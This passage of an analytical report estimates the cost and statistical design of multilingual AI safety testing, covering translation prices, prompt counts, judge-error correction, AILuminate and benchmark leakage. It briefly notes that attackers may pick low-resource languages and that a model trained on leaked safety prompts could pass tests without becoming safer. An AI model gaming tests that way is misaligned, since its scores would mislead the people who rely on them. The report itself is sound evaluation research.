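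The amount of text online doesn't predict the results well either. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about the same share of Common Crawl, but in Marx and Dunaiski's test conversations, most models behaved much the same in Afrikaans as in English and differed more in Swahili.

How far one language can stand in for another may also depend on the model. Aziz and colleagues tuned their classifier on one low-resource language and tested it on others. Its accuracy score fell only from 0.912 to 0.908 for Gemma, but from 0.804 to 0.628 for Llama.

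A decisive study would test models in some languages, predict their failure rates in others, and then run the tests there to check the predictions. It would cover several current models, languages from different families and with different scripts, and prompts by native writers as well as translations. It would also report the largest prediction error, since attackers can choose the language. If the largest error across 50 languages were two percentage points, a provider could reasonably test ten and skip the other 40. No published study seems to have done this, but Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts already exist in 60 languages, so a provider could start by using results from ten of them to predict the other 50.

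## What one more language costs and what the test is worth

Nobody has yet shown that safety results in a few languages predict results in the rest, so the only way to find out how safe a model is in Hausa is to test it in Hausa. The number of languages a rule can reasonably require therefore depends on how much it costs to test each one and what testers can learn at that price.

### One-off and repeated costs

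Testers pay for some of the work only once. Translators put the prompts into the new language, and native speakers adapt and check them. The rest comes back with every release: testers run the prompts, a model judge grades the answers, and people grade some or all of them again. For one language:

cost = *N* × (*t* + *k*) + *R* × *M* × *N* × (*a* + *h* × *g*)

*N* is the number of prompts, *R* the number of releases, and *M* the number of models tested at each release. Translating a prompt costs *t*, and adapting and checking it costs *k*. Producing an answer and grading it by machine costs *a*. People also grade a share *h* of the answers, at *g* each.

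Real prices are hard to find. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, a survey from Microsoft Research India, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) found that annotator pay was disclosed for only 17 of 51 multilingual benchmarks. The example below therefore uses prices from ordinary translation work and covers two very different cases.

*Bridging the Gap* (2024) describes a cheap case, in which freelancers translated a reasoning test into African languages for $0.0237 per word, which came to at least $8.75 an hour. They could use machine translation if they checked the output by hand.

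The expensive case uses the price list in *Budżet 2026* (2025), from the Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union. The Centre charges €91.50 to translate a page, €63 to compare a translation with the original, and €945 for a day of language consultancy. At 300 words per page, its translation costs about 31 cents a word. That rate is not unusual for specialist work. *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (2025) put the cost of professionally translating 136,656 words into French at about €50,000, or 37 cents a word.

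| Item | Cheap case | Expensive case | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a prompt (*t*) | $1.19 | $17.54 | 50 words per prompt, 300 words per page |
| Checking a prompt (*k*) | $0.29 | $12.08 | Cheap case: two minutes at $8.75 an hour |
| Running and machine grading an answer (*a*) | $0.02 | $0.02 | The whole figure |
| Human grading of an answer (*g*) | $0.44 | $6.79 | Three minutes per answer, eight-hour day |

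The conversion assumes $1.15 to the euro. The figure for *a* is deliberately high, because the 2024 experiment by Kanepajs and colleagues in the EU's official languages cost about half a cent per answer.

Testing two models in one more language with the joint exercise's full set of 699 prompts, and having people grade every answer, costs about $1,000 one-time plus $640 per release in the cheap case, or $20,700 one-time plus $9,500 per release in the expensive one. Computing accounts for only $28 of the cost of each release. Nearly everything else is wages, so the price of a language depends mostly on who does the work and where they live.

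Neither case includes recruiting and training graders, managing the project, or rewriting prompts to suit local conditions. Having a native speaker spend 15 minutes rewriting each prompt would add about $1,500 in the cheap case and $24,000 in the expensive one. The Centre also charges an extra €20 per page for confidential documents, or about €2,300 for the whole set.

### How many people each language adds

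Each added language raises the cost of testing by the same amount, but if testers start with the largest languages, each one covers fewer new people than the last. Ethnologue's *Summary by language size*, an older table of 7,099 languages, counts first-language speakers. The eight largest languages cover 41% of people, the largest 90 cover 80%, the largest 397 cover 94%, and the largest 1,353 cover 99%. Ethnologue's newer *What are the top 200 most spoken languages?* (2026) puts the share of people who speak one of the top 200 natively at over 88%, which fits this pattern.

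The next table assumes that testers always add the largest remaining language. It uses the same cost for English as for the other languages, which slightly overstates the cost. The shares for 10 and 24 languages are sums of the speaker numbers in the older table.

| Languages | People covered, by first language | One-off cost | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | $10,000 to $207,000 | $6,400 to $95,000 |
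| 24 | 58% | $25,000 to $497,000 | $15,000 to $229,000 |
| 100 | Just over 80% | $103,000 to $2.1 million | $64,000 to $952,000 |
| 1,000 | Between 94% and 99% | $1.0 million to $20.7 million | $640,000 to $9.5 million |

Expanding a test from 24 languages to 100 adds speakers who make up more than a fifth of humanity. Even at the high cost estimate, the $12 million AI Safety Fund could pay to build a test in 100 languages and run it for about ten releases. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to stop at ten languages.

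Cost is a better reason to stop somewhere before 1,000 languages. The table lists 1,811 languages with between 10,000 and 99,999 speakers each, about 34,000 on average. The first test in a language of that average size would cost between 5 and 89 cents per speaker, compared with a tiny fraction of a cent in Bengali, which has 242 million speakers. Five cents is still not much to protect somebody from dangerous medical advice, but that figure depends on hiring translators at a freelance rate, which may be impossible in a language with so few speakers.

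Counting second-language speakers makes coverage appear to rise faster with each added language. *Babel* (2025), which presents a family of open models, says that 25 languages reach more than 90% of the world's population. The 24 largest first languages cover only 58%, so most of the difference must come from second-language speakers, and adding up speakers language by language would count many bilingual people twice. Testing in English also doesn't protect a Hausa speaker who knows English when they write in Hausa.

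The curve also applies only to harm to ordinary users, because a determined attacker may prefer a language near the bottom of the table.

### How many prompts a language needs

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of prompts in English and 75% in Telugu. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If they use separate sets of prompts in the two languages, each needs about:

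*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. With *p*₁ = 0.85 and *p*₂ = 0.75, the answer is 247, so about 250 prompts per language are enough. A tester with a fixed budget could cover almost three times as many languages with 250 prompts each as with 699.

Detecting smaller differences between models takes far more prompts. Telling an 85% pass rate from an 80% one takes about 900 prompts per language, and telling 99% from 98% takes about 2,300, even though the second model fails twice as often. The best models now fail so rarely on simple requests that a short test can't rank them. If a model passes all 250 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

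Splitting the results by type of harm has the same effect. The joint exercise had 100 prompts on violent crime, which is enough to detect a gap of about 16 percentage points but not a gap of 10.

Testers can reduce the number by giving the model the same prompts in both languages. Some prompts are hard in any language, and comparing each answer with its counterpart removes that source of variation. The calculation then depends on *s*, the share of prompts on which the two languages get different verdicts, and *d*, the gap between the languages:

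*n* = 7.85 × (*s* − *d*²) / *d*²

If the English and Telugu verdicts were unrelated, they would differ on 32.5% of prompts, and the test would again need 247 prompts. If instead 13% of prompts get an acceptable answer only in English and 3% only in Telugu, the gap is still ten points. But *s*, the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ, is then 16%, and about 120 prompts are enough.

This saving applies only to translated prompts. Questions that Telugu speakers write themselves about local dangers have no English counterparts. Native prompts therefore cost more to write, and testers need about twice as many of them to measure a gap with English.

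Testing many languages also produces more false alarms. If a model is equally safe in all 24 official EU languages, 23 comparisons with English at the 5% level will still produce about one false alarm on average. A stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% raises the number of prompts required from 250 to about 480.

### When the judge creates the gap

These calculations assume correct grades. Model judges make mistakes, and in the joint exercise their grades differed from human grades far more often in some languages than in others. A judge can pass an unacceptable answer or fail an acceptable one, and the two errors move the score in opposite directions. The table gives an invented example.

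| Language | Truly acceptable | Acceptable answers the judge passes | Unacceptable answers the judge passes | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 97% | 10% | 84.0% |
| B | 85% | 86% | 10% | 74.6% |
| C | 75% | 98% | 40% | 83.5% |

The model is as safe in B as in English, but the judge's scores show a gap of more than nine points. In C the model is ten points worse than in English, but the scores show almost no difference. C is the more dangerous case, and a likely one, because judges often pass answers that open with a warning and then help anyway. In both languages the judge's verdicts would differ from people's on 11% to 14% of answers, well within the range the institutes found.

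Testers can correct the score if they know how often the judge makes each error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate both error rates from a sample that people and the judge have both graded. If *q* is the judge's score, *s* the share of acceptable answers it passes and *f* the share of unacceptable answers it passes, then:

true rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

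For C, this gives (0.835 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.75, which is correct. The sample has to come from the same language, because using the judge's English error rates would give 84% for C and hide the gap.

The correction also adds uncertainty, which the paper recommends including in the margin of error. Suppose people grade 200 of the 699 answers in C. Only about 50 of those will be unacceptable, so the estimate of *f* is rough, and the corrected score has a margin of about eight points either way. Averaging the 200 human grades without the judge would give a margin of six points.

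A simpler correction does better here. Testers take the average difference between the human and machine grades in the sample and add it to the judge's overall score. The margin in C falls to about five points, the same as 290 human grades would give without a judge. In English, where the judge is more accurate, this method makes 200 human grades as precise as about 390 without a judge. A good judge can halve the human grading needed, though testers still have to do the rest.

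A small test may not be worth using a judge for. Two models and 250 prompts produce 500 answers, which one person could grade in 25 hours at three minutes each. Judges save much more in tests with thousands of prompts, which testers need to find rare failures.

Human grades contain errors too. Vij and colleagues report that annotators in the joint exercise sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how such errors carry over into the correction. Testers who treat the human grade as the truth measure how well the judge agrees with that grader, which may differ from how often the judge is right. With only one grader in a language, testers cannot distinguish agreement from accuracy. A second grader for the sample of 200 would cost about $90 per model in the cheap case and is probably the best use of any leftover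 money.

### Tests that everyone could share

Developers could avoid most of the one-off cost by sharing prompts, but few shared safety tests exist outside the largest languages. The 51 benchmarks surveyed by Uppadhyay and colleagues cover 219 languages, but 82 of these appear in only one benchmark, so nobody can check a result in those languages against a second test.

Most of the benchmarks don't measure safety. For the languages with the least data, 29% of the entries are for translation, 25% for sentiment or classification, and 1% for safety. The survey's text gives only about 25 pairings of a safety dataset with a language, but its breakdown by resource level implies about 100. Low-resource languages have almost none on either count.

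The survey also found that 56% of dataset-language pairs are translations, and that the benchmarks with the most languages tend to have the least local content. This is to be expected from the prices above, because one English set can be translated into any number of languages, while native content has to be written from scratch in each.

Companies make little use of existing multilingual safety tests. Of 23 model releases between 2024 and 2026, only four came with multilingual safety results: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A.

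AILuminate, from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, is the most ambitious shared safety test. It covers 12 kinds of hazard with more than 24,000 prompts per language, half public for practice and half private for the official test. A model earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would fail about 12 of the 12,000 private prompts, which is enough to measure, but would usually fail none in a set of 250.

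MLCommons has added languages to its safety benchmark more slowly than it planned. At the launch in December 2024, it expected French, Chinese and Hindi versions in early 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). When the French version came out, Silicon Canals' *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1* reported that Chinese and Hindi were now due later in the year. MLCommons now publishes results only for English and French. It still describes Hindi as in development, and it lists Chinese as available in one place and in development in another.

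Translation prices alone can hardly explain the delay. Even at the Centre's rate and 50 words per prompt, translating 24,000 prompts into Hindi would cost about $420,000, a small sum for a project backed by some of the world's richest companies. AILuminate also relies on specially tuned model judges, and someone has to show that they work in Hindi before the grades can be trusted.

The next stage may be slower still but more useful. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes research on five languages, none of them African (Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese). The research uses more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images. The developers are writing the prompts for each culture instead of translating them, having native speakers check them, and adapting the 12 hazard categories to each region. Google, Microsoft, several universities and government bodies in Singapore and South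 Korea are taking part.

### Leaked tests

The more widely developers share a test, the more likely its prompts are to end up in training data, whether in English or in translation. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked seven recent models for such leakage on nine benchmarks. They used software to write nine paraphrases of each question, then compared each model's results on the original and the paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question, rather than learned how to answer it, should do better on the original.

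| Benchmark | What it tests | Combinations of model and language with signs of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | Recognising paraphrases | 67.9% |
| MGSM | Mathematics | 45.5% |
| AfriMGSM | Mathematics in African languages | 21.0% |
| Global MMLU | General knowledge | 1.7% |
| INCLUDE | General knowledge | 1.0% |
| MILU | Knowledge about India | 0.0% |

The clean benchmarks are newer, so they may not have had time to leak. The method is also uncertain. Earlier researchers using other methods found signs that Flores, a translation benchmark, had leaked into all seven models they checked, while this study found such signs in only 1.2% of combinations.

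None of these benchmarks tests safety. A leaked safety prompt would probably cause a different problem, because the model would learn to refuse that particular request without becoming any safer on others. Its score would rise without any benefit to users.

Leakage also turns the one-off cost into a repeated one. A language costs about $810 per release in the cheap case and $13,000 in the expensive one if its prompts last for six releases, but about $1,700 and $30,000 if they leak after a single use. Private prompts are therefore cheaper in the long run, even though other developers can't reuse them freely.

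### What machines have made cheaper

By late 2026, a rough translation costs almost nothing. The Translation Centre charges €0.30 per page for machine translation, or about €35 for all 699 prompts. But it charges €86 per page for a machine translation that a person has corrected to the standard of human work, only 6% less than for a translation from scratch.

The price list may understate the savings, because the fees also cover staff and buildings. The Centre expects 42% more pages of documents in 2026 than in its previous budget and plans to spend 16% less on outside translators, partly because of translation software. So the software seems to be making checked translations cheaper, at least in well-resourced European languages.

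Translation systems now also cover many more languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a Meta system that translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with at least some success. It translates well from just over 400, about twice as many as earlier systems. The smaller versions, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, match or beat a general model with 70 billion, so testers could run one on their own secure machines without sending dangerous prompts to an online service.

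Meta's researchers found that models can often understand a language that they can't write. Safety test prompts have to be written in the language, but grading the answers mostly requires reading it. In a rare language, software may therefore help with grading, by translating answers for an expert, before it can write usable prompts. For the rarest languages, the researchers measured quality largely on Bible passages, which is weak evidence of how well models handle slang or a disguised request for a weapon.

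Translation can still strip a prompt of its harmful intent, so *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) suggests combining it with scarce human work. A Cohere test of general writing ability does this, with 250 human-written prompts in each of seven languages and 200 machine-translated prompts in each of 101. A safety test could likewise use prompts written by native speakers where writers are available and a translated core set everywhere else.

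AI judges have probably improved most in the largest languages. On Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 95 in English and 94 in both Chinese and Hindi. But that benchmark tests ability, and a model that is fluent in Hindi can still misjudge which answers are dangerous. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Briakou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed the limits of automatic grades by comparing them with human ones in a benchmark of 30 languages.

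People who can grade everyday answers are not always scarce. Karya, an Indian data organisation, reports collecting 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages in three weeks, more than six times what the worked example needs for ten languages. Many smaller languages also have translators. Google's *SMOL* (2025) contains 863 sentences that professionals translated into 81 under-represented languages, a task roughly similar to translating 699 prompts.

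For the French corpus, software drafted the French and people corrected it, so that the money could go to human translation into France's low-resource regional languages. A safety tester could likewise accept corrected machine translation in French or German and pay native speakers to write in Hausa or Telugu.

Money helps less where few people write the language or know the subject. Someone who marks an answer about maternal health in Hausa has to know both medicine and Hausa, and three minutes at a freelancer's wage will not pay for that expertise. In mainly spoken languages, even transcribing speech takes a lot of work. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025), ten native speakers corrected software's transcripts of Bambara, a language of Mali. Each hour of speech took 30 hours of work in the laboratory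 and 36 outside it. If two voice assistants each gave a one-minute answer to 699 questions, transcribing the answers for a model judge would take about 700 hours per release, while a Bambara speaker could listen to them all in less than 24.
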